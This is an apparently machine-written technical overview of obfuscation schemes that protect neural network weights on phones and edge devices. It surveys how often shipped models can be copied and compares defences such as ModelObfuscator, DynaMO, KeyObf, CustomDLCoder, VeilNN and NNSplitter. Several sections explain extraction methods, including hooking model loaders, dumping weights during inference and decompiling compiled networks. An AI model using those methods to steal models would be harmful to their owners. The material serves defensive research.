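# Model obfuscation for protecting neural networks on edge devices

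## Why a model on a device can be copied, and what obfuscation should achieve

Model obfuscation is a way to protect a trained neural network that has to run on hardware its owner does not control, such as a phone, a camera or a car. Before shipping the network, the owner alters its weights, structure or code so that a network copied from the device's files gives wrong answers. The device itself still produces correct answers by using a secret, usually stored in a protected part of the processor.

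A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network does its task, are the main thing worth stealing. Someone can copy in seconds what took data, computing time and skilled people to produce. *TZ-LLM* (2025), a paper on language models on phones, notes that developing such a model may cost millions of dollars. Companies still put models on devices. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences for mobile AI, that local processing keeps the user's data on the phone, removes the wait for a remote server and works without a connection.

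### How a model gets onto a phone, and off it again

Developers usually put a model on an Android device using TFLite (now LiteRT), Google's format for small devices. As *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes, a developer trains a network or adapts one from a public library, converts it to a TFLite file, and packs that file into the app that users download. Conversion often includes quantisation, which rounds the weights to short integers to save space. Apple's Core ML and PyTorch's ExecuTorch produce equivalent files. Each file holds the list of operations as well as the weights, because the phone needs both to run the network.

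A free tool can unpack an Android app, and according to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025), most models are in one of two standard folders. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains why a model is easier to find than a secret inside an ordinary program. A compiled program consists of machine instructions, whereas a model is a data file that separate software, the inference engine, reads and executes. Only a few engines are widely used, most are open source, and each has a recognisable file format. The three researchers, from Skyld AI, tested this on SafetyCore, an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024 to detect nudity in images. Among the files the service had downloaded to a Pixel 6, they found one with the characters "TFL3" at byte offset 4, the signature of a TFLite model.

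Quantisation did not stop Guyomard and colleagues from rebuilding the network. A quantised weight q comes with a scale s and an offset z, and s(q − z) recovers the original weight to within rounding error. They rebuilt the network this way and saw no significant difference between it and the shipped model.

Encrypting the file defeats this kind of search, but the app has to decrypt the model before running it. An attacker with privileged access to the phone can attach an instrumentation tool such as Frida to the function that loads the model and copy the decrypted model. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) notes that on edge devices in general, a network may be encrypted in storage and authenticated at boot and still expose its parameters while it runs. The operating system offers little protection. Owners can jailbreak their phones, and *FlexServe* (2026) points out that mobile kernels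 are large and prone to bugs, so attackers can take one over and read the weights during inference.

### How many models ship unprotected

Since 2019, researchers have counted how many apps leave their models open to copying. Their totals differ considerably, partly because they count different things. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) covered 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese markets and found that 41% of those with on-device machine learning did not protect their models. *NeuroDeX* (2025), summarizing that study, reports that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that tried to protect them.

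In their survey of model extraction, also shortened to *SoK*, Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise on about 210,000 Android packages from 2020 onwards. They found 16,500 models, or 3,000 after removing duplicates. They could read 48.81% of all models as plaintext, but only 33.83% of the distinct ones, which implies that developers reuse unprotected models more often than protected ones.

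The share of unprotected models looks much higher in *THEMIS*, a 2025 study. Huang and colleagues crawled 63,121 Google Play apps in categories where computer vision is common, and found 403 that contained TFLite models. Those apps held 1,345 unencrypted models and 21 encrypted ones, so over 98% were unencrypted. That share is probably too high for apps in general, because the researchers identified apps by TFLite keywords and typical file names, which would have missed well-disguised models. The earlier survey also covered many frameworks besides TFLite. The two results are better read as a range for the share of unprotected models, from a third of distinct models to nearly all the easily recognised ones.

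A count from November 2026 covers the models that Apple builds into its own systems, but not those in third-party apps. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 Core ML artefacts from system images and devices, including copies of the same model on different platforms. The learned parameters were in plaintext in 368 of them, and the researchers' analyser recognised no encryption in any of the container formats. Their test for plaintext was lenient in places, as 43 of the 281 weight files behind the finding passed on samples in which every value was the same.

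Evidence conflicts on how much encryption helps when developers use it. *THEMIS* recovered 90.48% of its 21 encrypted models, against 33.33% with an older method. Nayan and colleagues tried that older method on ten encrypted models and did not get a single complete and useful one. Some apps resisted instrumentation, and others required a local bank account or a phone number from a particular country before the machine-learning feature would start. Encryption evidently stops an attacker from extracting thousands of models, but it does much less against someone who wants one particular model and has time to spend on it. An attacker must also work out what the inputs and outputs mean, but this step can be automated too. *NeuroDeX* reports that a tool called DeMistify extracted models from apps and successfully ran 82.73% of them.

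### The attacker and the trusted part of the device

If the attacker can read the phone's memory, lasting protection needs a place the attacker cannot read. Many processors have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose contents stay hidden from the device's holder even if an attacker controls the operating system. Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone are common examples. Everything outside the TEE is untrusted, including the operating system, main memory and the graphics processor. TEEs have little secure memory and compute slowly, so it is hard to run a whole large model inside one. Most published schemes therefore split the work between the TEE and the untrusted side, and how they split it depends on what a network layer computes.

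Most of the computation in a layer is a matrix product. The input is a matrix X with n columns and m rows, one for each piece of text (token) or patch of an image. The weights form a matrix W, assumed here to be n × n for simplicity, and the result is XW. Computing it takes about mn² multiplications. In BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, n is 768 for a typical layer, so an input of 768 tokens requires roughly 450 million multiplications. Software commonly handles the convolution layers of image networks in the same way, by copying each small patch of the image into a row of X. Light operations such as normalisation, which have few or no weights, run between these products.

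*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting division of labour. The TEE performs the light operations. The graphics processor computes the matrix products using a disguised version of W, and the TEE then corrects the result.

Few developers train W from scratch. The defender, usually the model's owner, starts from a public pretrained model, called a public checkpoint, and fine-tunes it by continuing to train it on private data for a particular task. The private model therefore has the same architecture as the public one and similar weights, and several attacks exploit this resemblance.

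The threat model in Zhou and colleagues is typical of the field. The attacker owns the device and follows the protocol, but records everything that happens outside the TEE: the disguised weights, the inputs sent to the graphics processor and the products it returns. If a scheme changes its secret every few rounds, the attacker keeps a copy of each version. The attacker has identified the public checkpoint using standard fingerprinting techniques, and knows which scheme the defender uses but not the random values that the TEE drew for it. The attacker also has some labelled examples of the task, typically less than 1% of the original training set, collected by querying the deployed model. For CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, 1% is about five pictures per class.

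With these materials the attacker builds a surrogate, a copy that does the private model's task but need not have identical weights. Zhou and colleagues leave out attacks on the TEE hardware, such as measuring its timing or power use, and graphics processors that have their own trusted environments. In *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues observe that mobile products have so far made only limited use of TEE protection and that supporting third-party models is complicated. An ordinary app developer may therefore be unable to use a scheme that is sound under this threat model.

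### What counts as obfuscation

Zhou and colleagues formally define an obfuscation as a pair of operations. The first, O, turns the weight matrix W into a disguised matrix O(W), which the untrusted side may see. The second, R, runs inside the TEE and turns the product that the untrusted side returns into the product that the network needs. The pair must satisfy three requirements.

- **Correctness.** For every input X, R(X·O(W)) = XW. The authorised user gets the same result as without protection.
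- **Low cost inside the TEE.** Disguising and recovering together must take far less work than computing XW. Otherwise the TEE gains nothing by handing the product over.
- **Resistance to copying.** An attacker with a set number of observations and a set amount of task data should not be able to build a surrogate nearly as accurate as the private model. For classification tasks Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful when the surrogate comes within five percentage points.

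Anyone can check the first two requirements with algebra and a count of operations. For practical schemes, the evidence for the third is usually that the attacks tried so far have failed, and a new attack can overturn it. Published work in this area leans towards defence. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that half of the defence papers dealt with intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

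Some obfuscation methods change the model's file, its structure or the surrounding code without using a TEE. The same three requirements apply, but the app's own program performs the recovery.

A simple scheme shows how the requirements conflict. The TEE draws a random matrix M, the same size as W and with independent Gaussian entries, and releases W + M. A matrix that the defender adds to the weights like this is called a mask. The graphics processor computes X(W + M), which equals XW + XM, and the TEE subtracts XM. For example, suppose X is the single row (1, 2) and W has rows (3, 1) and (0, 4), so the correct result is XW = (3, 9). If the mask has rows (5, −2) and (7, 3), the attacker sees a matrix with rows (8, −1) and (7, 7). The graphics processor returns (22, 13), and the TEE computes XM = (19, 4) and subtracts it to get (3, 9).

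The scheme is correct for every input. With a fresh mask whose entries are large compared with the weights, it is also very hard to break, because noise covers every entry of W and an attacker cannot infer any mask entry from the others. But the TEE has to compute XM before subtracting it, and M is as large and dense as W. This takes another mn² multiplications, which it cannot do in advance because X depends on the user's input. The TEE could compute XW itself with the same number of multiplications and send nothing to the graphics processor.

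Practical schemes therefore use masks and other transformations with some regular structure, so that undoing them takes little computation. For example, a mask may be zero almost everywhere, or a scheme may only reorder the columns of W. An attacker can look for the same structure.

Three other techniques have related aims. File encryption protects a model in storage and in transit. It is fast, and Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte file on a Pixel 6 in 0.02 seconds. Its protection ends when the app loads the decrypted model into ordinary memory, whereas obfuscated weights stay disguised while the processor works on them. Watermarking hides a mark in a model so that the owner can later prove a suspect copy came from it, but it does not prevent copying. Homomorphic encryption allows computation directly on encrypted numbers, so in principle it could keep the weights secret throughout,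 but Nayan and colleagues judge its overhead far too great for real applications.

An attacker can also copy a model without reading its weights. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks in which the attacker sends a model many inputs and trains a substitute on its outputs. Weight obfuscation cannot stop this by itself, because the correctness requirement ensures that the obfuscated model still gives correct outputs.

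### Measuring protection

Authorised accuracy is the accuracy of the protected model when the secret is present. It equals the original model's accuracy if the scheme meets the correctness requirement exactly. Unauthorised accuracy is the accuracy of the obfuscated weights when run unchanged, without the secret. Surrogate accuracy is the accuracy of the attacker's copy after the attacker has repaired it as far as possible.

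The surrogate's accuracy can be compared with two other accuracies. The white-box bound is the accuracy an attacker gets when the weights are fully exposed. The black-box reference is the accuracy from fine-tuning the public checkpoint on the attacker's small set of task data, without using the obfuscated weights. Obfuscation can't prevent this fine-tuning, so a defence succeeds when the surrogate is no more accurate than the black-box reference.

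Papers that propose an obfuscation scheme often lead with low unauthorised accuracy, which is weak evidence that the scheme protects the model. Suppose a defender multiplied the weights of a classifier's last layer by −1. The network would rank the classes in reverse order, and its accuracy would fall to almost nothing, but an attacker could undo the damage by changing the signs back. Low accuracy shows that the weights are unusable in their present form, but not how hard they are to restore.

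Zhou and colleagues found the same thing in experiments with published schemes. The table gives some of their results for NNSplitter, which changes a small fraction of the weights. ViT-Base is an image model, used here to classify CIFAR-100 photographs. In SST-2, a model decides whether a sentence is positive or negative, and in MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last row averages ten combinations of model and task, and the guessing column is calculated from the number of possible answers.

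| Model and task | Random guessing | Exposed obfuscated model | Recovered surrogate | White-box bound | Black-box reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1.94% | 90.28% | 90.44% | 68.44% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 50% | 49.02% | 93.16% | 93.16% | 58.20% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 33% | 34.18% | 89.26% | 91.41% | 72.36% |
| Average of ten | 40% | 39.61% | 90.54% | 91.11% | 62.51% |

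The attack on NNSplitter's ViT-Base model recovers nearly all the value of the private weights, even though the protection seems close to perfect when judged by the exposed model alone, whose output is no better than guessing. After the attack, the surrogate comes within 0.2 points of the white-box bound and almost 22 points above the black-box reference. The other five configurations in the study, four published schemes and one combination of their techniques, fared no better. The exposed models averaged about 40% and the recovered surrogates about 90%.

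Both reference points are measurements rather than mathematical limits. Zhou and colleagues ran each setting once, and in one case a ViT-Base surrogate reached 90.62%, slightly above its "bound" of 90.44%, so gaps of a fraction of a percentage point mean little. A surrogate can also finish below the black-box reference if the obfuscated weights are a worse starting point for training than the public checkpoint. An attacker who noticed this would discard the weights and train from the checkpoint, so a surrogate accuracy far below the reference adds no real protection. The reference tends to rise as the attacker gets more task data, so surrogate accuracies from studies that allow 1% of the training set are not directly comparable with those from studies that allow 10%.

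## Hiding the model's file, structure and code

Developers who cannot use a TEE can still obfuscate a model in software. Such schemes work on any phone, but the attacker then has both the disguised model and the means to recover the original.

### ModelObfuscator's five changes

The TFLite library, which reads the model file and runs it, is open source and accepts custom operations. In *ModelObfuscator*, Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023) used this to build a tool that alters the file and compiles a matching version of the library. The developer ships the altered file and the library together.

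The tool first renames the layers. An ordinary file labels every convolution "Conv2D", but the tool gives each one a different random name, such as "Tozwyu", and adds a copy of the convolution code to the library under that name. The attacker therefore cannot tell that two convolutions do the same thing.

Parameter encapsulation then moves the weights out of the file and into the compiled code of each layer. Suppose a layer computes σ(WᵀX + b), where W is the weights, b is a list of added constants (the bias) and σ is a simple function applied to each result. The file shows this layer only as g(X), with W and b inside the compiled code for g. This shrinks the file to a few kilobytes.

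The other three changes falsify the structure. Structure obfuscation replaces the output size recorded in the file for each layer with either a random size or the largest in the network. Shortcut injection adds false connections between layers, and extra-layer injection adds false layers. The modified library ignores the false sizes, connections and layers when it runs the model, so the real arithmetic stays the same. On 1,000 random inputs, the ten test models gave exactly the same outputs as before.

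Zhou and colleagues tested the tool against three programs that convert TFLite models to other formats, a parser that reads the model file directly, and Smart App Attack, which looks for a public model with similar structure and weights. Without obfuscation, each converter converted nine or ten of the ten models, the parser read all ten, and Smart App Attack found a match for eight. None succeeded once the tool had applied all five changes.

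However, any one of the five changes stopped the converters and the parser, even false shortcuts, which leave every weight in the file. These tests therefore show that standard tools fail on an unfamiliar file, but they don't show that the weights are hard to get. Smart App Attack was a harder test. Parameter encapsulation by itself cut its matches from eight to two, and none of the other changes had any effect on their own.

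Adding 20 false shortcuts and 20 false layers raised the average time for 1,000 inputs on a workstation only slightly, from 108.8 to 110.2 seconds. Peak memory rose by about 20%, from 62.2 to 74.8 megabytes. The app also grows, because each renamed layer needs its own copy of the code. The model and library together grew by between 3.2 and 59.8 megabytes, depending on the model.

### Reading the weights while the model runs

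ModelObfuscator leaves the weights inside a compiled library, and its designers expected that extracting them would take considerable manual work. *DynaMO* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a later paper with the same lead author, showed that an attacker can skip that work. However the file is obfuscated, the layer's code has to pass the true weights to the multiplication routine when the model runs, and the paper's tool, DLModelExplorer, copies them at that moment. The tool resembles the method that Guyomard and colleagues describe for encrypted models, but it works layer by layer instead of capturing the whole file.

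DLModelExplorer relies on dynamic instrumentation, inserting extra code into a program while it runs. TFLite uses the same step to prepare the weights of different layers, and its source is public, so the tool can recognise that step in the library and save the weights that pass through it.

To find false layers, DLModelExplorer replaces one layer at a time with code that copies the input to the output. If the model's answer does not change, the layer was false. The tool then works out what each real layer does. If a layer has weights, the tool identifies its type from the sizes of its input, weights and output. For a layer without weights, it tries known operations until one reproduces the recorded output.

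DLModelExplorer recovered 98.76% of the weights from the ten models in the earlier study, which were protected by renaming, encapsulation and extra layers. It distinguished real layers from false ones with 99.89% accuracy and correctly identified 98.39% of the operations. The whole process took 5 to 20 minutes per model.

The MindSpore framework can obfuscate a model so that it gives correct results only when the app passes it an extra argument, which acts as a password. This does not help if the app supplies the password, because an attacker can unpack the app, trace how it calls the model and read the argument.

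### Coupled scaling

DLModelExplorer succeeds because the correct weights appear in memory at some point. In response, Zhou and colleagues proposed DynaMO, a defence that is designed to prevent many of the correct weights from ever appearing in memory.

In coupled scaling, DynaMO multiplies a layer's weights by a secret number α and builds the division by α into the weights of a later layer, so the program contains only ordinary-looking layers. Dividing the first layer's output by α would also give the right answer, but it would add a step to the code, and the attacker could read α from that step.

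Suppose two layers each handle a single number. The first has weight W₁ = 2 and bias b₁ = 1, and the second has W₂ = 3 and b₂ = 4. For an input of 5, the first layer outputs 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 and the second outputs 3 × 11 + 4 = 37. Setting α = 0.5 changes the first layer's weight to 1 and its bias to 0.5, and the second layer's weight to 3 / 0.5 = 6. The first layer now outputs 1 × 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, and the second still outputs 6 × 5.5 + 4 = 37. An attacker watching the program sees the weights 1 and 6 and the intermediate value 5.5, but never the original 2, 3 or 11.

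The same rule works for a chain of n linear layers. The defender multiplies the first layer's weights by α, divides the last layer's weights by α, and multiplies every bias except the last by α. Each layer before the last then outputs α times its usual value, and the last layer cancels the factor. The last bias must stay unchanged because the layer adds it after the cancellation. Dividing it by α would turn 37 into 41 in the example.

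Real networks have nonlinear functions between the layers. The most common in image networks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying its input by any positive α multiplies its output by the same α: ReLU(αx) = α·ReLU(x).

Many models on phones use a clipped ReLU, which also cuts off values above a limit β. Scaling a layer's output before it is clipped can change the result. Suppose β is 6 and the scaling factor α is 0.5. The original first layer outputs 11, which the function clips to 6. The scaled layer outputs 5.5, which is under the limit, so doubling it afterwards gives 11 instead of 6. DynaMO solves this by adding a layer that divides by α and then clips again, which brings 11 back to 6.

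This repair works for every input if α is between 0 and 1. With α = 2, an output of 4 would become 8, the function would clip it to 6, and halving that would give 3, with no way to recover the original 4. Functions such as GELU, common in transformers, do not preserve scaling at all, so the defender has to cancel α before applying them.

DynaMO chooses many pairs of layers at random. It also adds extra layers that do some of the real scaling, so removing one changes the model's output and DLModelExplorer's test for false layers fails. With up to 30 extra layers, DLModelExplorer recovered 52.52% of the weights and correctly identified 0.5% of the added layers. On a Xiaomi phone, the average time for 1,000 inputs rose from 73.9 to 74.8 seconds.

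These results exaggerate the protection. Zhou and colleagues counted weights as recovered only if they matched the originals to within 0.0001, so a correctly copied but scaled weight counted as a failure. An attacker does not need the original weights, though. In the example, someone who copies the weights 1 and 6 with the biases 0.5 and 4 has a network that turns 5 into 37. Mistaking an extra layer for an original one also lowers the attacker's score, but a copy that keeps the extra layer still works.

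Coupled scaling hides the original numbers, which may help against an attacker who wants to compare them with a public model. It does not stop anyone from copying the scaled network.

### Tying the scaling to a key

KeyObf, from *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), partly closes this gap by leaving part of the correction out of the shipped model. It splits the recovery factor 1/α into the product of an embedded factor, which goes into the weights, and a key factor, which stays out of the package.

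In the earlier example, suppose an added layer between the two original ones has to turn 5.5 back into 11, so 1/α = 2. The owner could choose a key factor of 20 and ship an embedded factor of 0.1. The added layer then outputs 0.55. The app multiplies this by the key factor to restore 11, and the network outputs 37. Without the key factor, the network outputs 3 × 0.55 + 4 = 5.65.

The owner derives the key factors from a master key and encrypts them separately for each user. Each user receives a personal key and a credential file containing the encrypted factors. The app's library checks the credential, decrypts the factors and applies them as the model runs. Adding a user requires a new credential but no change to the model.

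Song and colleagues tested KeyObf on six image networks trained on CIFAR-100: VGG11, MobileNetV2 and four sizes of ResNet. With the right key, average accuracy was 71.38%, compared with 71.39% for the original networks. Mean inference time rose from 208.65 to 391.31 milliseconds, an increase of 88%. The slowdown ranged from 21% for MobileNetV2 to 125% for ResNet44.

The key accounts for very little of this, since the same scheme without it took 390.01 milliseconds. In the same tests, ModelObfuscator averaged 335.00 milliseconds and DynaMO 388.00. In the studies that introduced them, ModelObfuscator slowed models by only about 1%, and DynaMO by about 1% on a phone and 4% on a workstation. Those studies used different models and machines, so a developer should measure the overhead on the intended device.

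In reverse-engineering tests, three format converters, a file parser and an attempt to imitate the model from its inputs and outputs all worked on the original models but failed on models obfuscated with KeyObf. The imitation failed because the model gave invalid outputs, but an authorised user would receive valid ones. DLModelExplorer still extracted 48.9% of the weights from KeyObf models, with or without the key, compared with 51.6% from DynaMO models.

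An attacker who controls the device can also modify the app to skip the credential check. When Song and colleagues did this, a version of the scheme without key factors ran normally, while the full version gave invalid output. They then tried to find the missing factors for ResNet56. The simulated attacker knew how many factors there were and that each was between 10 and 50. The attacker also had 100 labelled pictures and could test up to 2,000 guesses. A trial succeeded if the model regained at least 90% of its original accuracy.

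| How KeyObf assigns the factors | Number of factors | Successful trials | Mean accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole model | 1 | 3 of 3 | 71.1% |
| One per scaled position | 10 | 3 of 3 | 68.2% |
| One per 16 channels | 22 | 1 of 3 | 63.9% |
| One per 8 channels | 44 | 0 of 3 | 52.6% |
| One per 4 channels | 88 | 0 of 3 | 7.2% |
| One per channel | 352 | 0 of 3 | 1.9% |

A channel is a feature map produced by a convolution layer. The unmodified model scores 72.61%, so ten factors give almost no protection, but the search with 352 factors did little better than guessing.

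The search was weak, however, because for more than one factor it used an evolutionary method that learns only from the overall score of each guess. An attacker who has extracted the network could calculate how the error changes with each factor and adjust all 352 together, as in ordinary training. *NeuroDeX* describes a similar technique for quantised models in which every layer's weights are off by an unknown multiple. It keeps the weights fixed and learns only the multiples, which requires little data. Song and colleagues showed that blind guessing fails, but they did not test whether training would succeed.

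KeyObf also relies on authorised users not sharing their keys and outsiders never obtaining one. But the usual attacker in this field owns a device on which the model works, and can read the factors there because the library decrypts them into ordinary memory. In the example, recording a single run would be enough to recover the factor of 20, since 0.55 enters the correction step and 11 leaves it. All users receive the same factors under different encryption, so one user who extracts them can unlock every copy. Song and colleagues leave the protection of the factors on the device to future work. Applying the factors inside a TEE would hide them, but KeyObf is meant to avoid special hardware.

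### Turning the model into a program

CustomDLCoder removes the model file. In *Model-less Is the Best Model*, Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2024) observe that TFLite contains code for many devices and data types, while a particular model needs only a small part of it. Their tool finds the code that each layer uses, fills in the settings and weights, and joins the pieces into a C++ program. Some settings depend on the state of the device, so the tool tries the possible values until the program's output matches the original model's. The developer compiles this program and ships it without a model file or a general library.

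This cut average inference time on a phone by 24.3% and memory use by 36.0% across eleven models, including the language model GPT-2. The models' outputs did not change.

CustomDLCoder also makes the model harder to find. A tool that searches for telltale file names and keywords found all eleven models both in their original form and after ModelObfuscator had disguised them, but none after CustomDLCoder had converted them. CustomDLCoder also left no model file for the format converters to work on.

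Zhou and colleagues did not test the programs against a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs readable code from machine instructions. Decompilers for neural networks already existed. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (2022) presents BTD, which recovers a network's operations, connections and weights from programs for Intel-type processors.

NeuroDeX also handles Arm processors and quantised models. It gives the decompiled code of each function to a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, which identifies the operation. NeuroDeX then runs the program and records where each function reads and writes in memory. If one function reads from where another wrote, the two layers must be connected. NeuroDeX also copies the weights from memory. One arbitrary input is enough because every input passes through the whole network, whereas an ordinary program may have branches that run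 only in rare cases.

*NeuroDeX* rebuilt all 88 of its unquantised test programs almost exactly, after some recognition errors were corrected. Those programs came from two standard compilers, TVM and GLOW, so the result does not prove that NeuroDeX would work on CustomDLCoder's output. But that output also keeps its weights in memory, and its code comes from a public library that an attacker can study. A developer could scramble the C++ code with existing tools, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, although they did not test how much this helps. NeuroDeX also weakens the argument that reading a compiled library takes too much manual work, because a language model did much of the reading.

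### Giving each device a different model

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeilNN, which is designed to limit the harm to other users if an attacker extracts a model. It mainly addresses adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. If every phone runs the same network, an attacker can design such inputs on one phone and use them on all the others. VeilNN therefore gives each user a different variant of the network.

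Some of VeilNN's changes affect only the network's structure. It can split a layer in two and join the outputs, merge separate layers into one, or add groups of neurons whose effects cancel out. These changes leave the network's answers the same, so an adversarial example that works on one variant would work on all of them.

VeilNN therefore changes the weights as well. It factors a layer's weight matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values. These values measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions, and VeilNN adds different random noise to them for each device. This breaks the correctness requirement, because the variants no longer compute exactly the same function as the original.

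Zhang and colleagues support the method with a formula in which the success of a transferred attack is at most proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between the most damaging input changes for two variants. If no singular value changes by more than 10%, cos θ is at least 0.98, so the formula guarantees very little reduction in attack success, and the case for VeilNN depends on its experiments.

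In those experiments, VeilNN at the recommended strengths blocked an average of 49.19% of attacks transferred to other devices, ranging from 43.74% to 57.71% across five attack methods. The variants' accuracy differed from the original model's by an average of 3.29%.

At the upper end of the recommended range, attacks designed on one variant succeeded against other devices 45.51% of the time, compared with 80.03% for attacks designed on the original model. The owner therefore has to keep the original secret even after shipping the variants. Zhang and colleagues also warn that someone with several variants could compare them statistically to reconstruct the original weights. VeilNN's structural changes are meant to make that comparison harder.

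A thief who only wants a working model needs just one variant. Zhang and colleagues report that VeilNN stopped direct extraction under the settings used in the ModelObfuscator and CustomDLCoder studies. They report only whether each type of attack succeeded, not the accuracy of any surrogate model.

### What software alone can promise

All five schemes must produce correct answers on a device that the attacker controls and can read in full. The attacker can therefore record every calculation. Scrambling the code or changing the weights makes the recording harder to interpret, but the recording still contains everything needed to repeat the calculation.

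An attacker who wants to use the model in another app may not have to interpret it. They could copy the library and model file together and call them as the original app does. None of the file or structure changes prevents this. KeyObf stops an attacker who has only the package, but not one who also has a working key and credential.

Software can delay theft and restrict who can use a model. It can stop a thief from collecting models from thousands of apps with standard tools, and it can make a leaked package useless to people without a key. That may be enough for a model that the developer replaces every few weeks, but it is a poor way to protect one that stays valuable for years, because a single successful extraction produces a permanent copy.

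It is hard to estimate how long the delay would be from the published tests, which mostly count failed conversions or exactly matching weights. DynaMO shows that a copy can work fully even when few of its weights match exactly. A better test would give the attacker a device with a valid key, the ability to record the model as it runs and some labelled data, and then measure the accuracy of the surrogate the attacker builds.

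## Corrupting a few chosen weights or layers

On a device with a TEE, the defender can keep part of the correction where the attacker cannot read it. That part must be small because the TEE has limited capacity, so one approach is to damage the network in only a few places and store the repairs in the TEE.

### The sparse mask

A sparse mask is a matrix S, the same size as the weight matrix W, in which nearly every entry is zero. The defender releases W + S, and the TEE subtracts XS from the result, as with the dense random mask in the first section. This subtraction takes little computation because S is mostly zeros.

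In that section's example, X is the row (1, 2), W has rows (3, 1) and (0, 4), and the correct result is (3, 9). Suppose S is zero except for a 5 in the top right corner. The attacker sees a matrix with rows (3, 6) and (0, 4), and the graphics processor returns (3, 14). The TEE multiplies the first input by 5 and subtracts the product from the second output, which gives (3, 9).

For each non-zero entry, the TEE performs one multiplication per row of X. With k such entries and m rows, it performs mk multiplications instead of mn². A typical BERT-Base layer has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. Masking 1% of them requires about 4.5 million multiplications for an input of 768 tokens, compared with roughly 450 million for the whole product.

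The TEE has to make the correction before the layer's nonlinear function, because subtracting XS afterwards would not restore the correct output. It also has to hide the data it passes back. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that an attacker who sees enough inputs and outputs of a linear layer can calculate its hidden weights by solving linear equations. A common remedy is a one-time pad, in which the TEE adds random numbers to the data before sending it out and later subtracts their effect. It can calculate that effect in advance because the random numbers do not depend on the user's input.

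### Why the choice of weights matters

A sparse mask only helps if a few wrong weights can ruin a network, and randomly chosen ones usually can't. Each output of a layer is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and one wrong weight changes only one of them. If a few wrong weights are scattered among millions, most sums shift only slightly.

Changes to weights do far more harm when they are large and fall in the same filter, the group of weights that produces one channel of a convolution layer's output. Their errors add up in that channel, which is an input to every filter in the next layer. A convolution also applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a single wrong weight affects the whole channel.

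Magnitude, an early scheme that Hou and colleagues published in 2021, is based on the idea that large weights matter most. In its recommended setting, the TEE keeps the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values and the graphics processor handles the rest. Leaving a weight out is the same as adding its negative, so Zhou, Li and colleagues classify Magnitude as a sparse mask. In a network with 28 million weights, 1% is still about 280,000 values, and the TEE must also store their positions.

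### How NNSplitter chooses weights

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *NNSplitter*, reduced the secret to a few hundred numbers by searching for the most damaging changes. Their tool works as follows:

1. It finds the median weight in each layer and averages these medians to get a constant c. Only weights within a small distance ε of c may change. For the image network VGG-11 trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, c is −0.0017 and ε is 0.0001.
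2. A small recurrent network, called the controller, picks one or more filters in every layer.
3. An optimiser changes the eligible weights in those filters to make the network's classification error as large as possible. A penalty keeps the number of changes low. New values must stay within 95% of the original network's smallest and largest weights, so that they do not stick out.
4. The tool measures the damaged network's accuracy on separate labelled pictures. The reward is minus the accuracy, so a fall from 60% to 20% raises the reward from −0.6 to −0.2.
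5. The tool adjusts the controller so that it becomes more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. It then returns to step 2, and stops when the reward no longer rises.

The controller needs reinforcement learning because accuracy is not a smooth function of which filters it picks, so the tool cannot calculate a gradient for that choice.

The TEE stores the positions of the altered weights and the single value c. All of these weights were originally close to c, so the TEE can use c in place of each one. For 300 altered weights it stores 301 numbers, instead of the 600 it would need to store a position and a separate value for each. This restores the weights only approximately, but authorised accuracy was the same as the original in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset that Zhou, Luo and colleagues tried, and 0.01 percentage points lower in the other two.

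Corrupting 300 chosen weights lowered VGG-11's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 93.73% to 10.23%, about the same as guessing, while corrupting 300 random weights lowered it only to 92.49%. A chart caption in the paper gives the dataset as CIFAR-10, but the text's Fashion-MNIST is almost certainly right, because the undamaged CIFAR-10 model scores 92.39%, not 93.73%.

The next table gives further results from the same study. The last column shows the effect of altering the same number of weights at random positions.

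| Dataset and network | Weights in network | Original accuracy | Weights altered | Accuracy, chosen weights | Accuracy, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-11 | 28.14 million | 93.73% | 313 | 10.00% | 92.90% |
| Fashion-MNIST, MobileNet-v2 | 2.24 million | 93.97% | 340 | 10.00% | 86.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 11.17 million | 93.07% | 275 | 10.00% | 91.35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-v2 | 2.24 million | 93.91% | 835 | 10.48% | 78.18% |
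| CIFAR-100, VGG-11 | 9.80 million | 70.50% | 782 | 1.34% | 64.34% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNet-v2 | 2.25 million | 74.29% | 447 | 1.00% | 50.92% |

The optimiser also set the randomly chosen weights to the most harmful values it could find, so the gap comes from which weights were changed. Random changes are sometimes harmful too, lowering the accuracy of MobileNet-v2, a compact network, by over 23 points on CIFAR-100.

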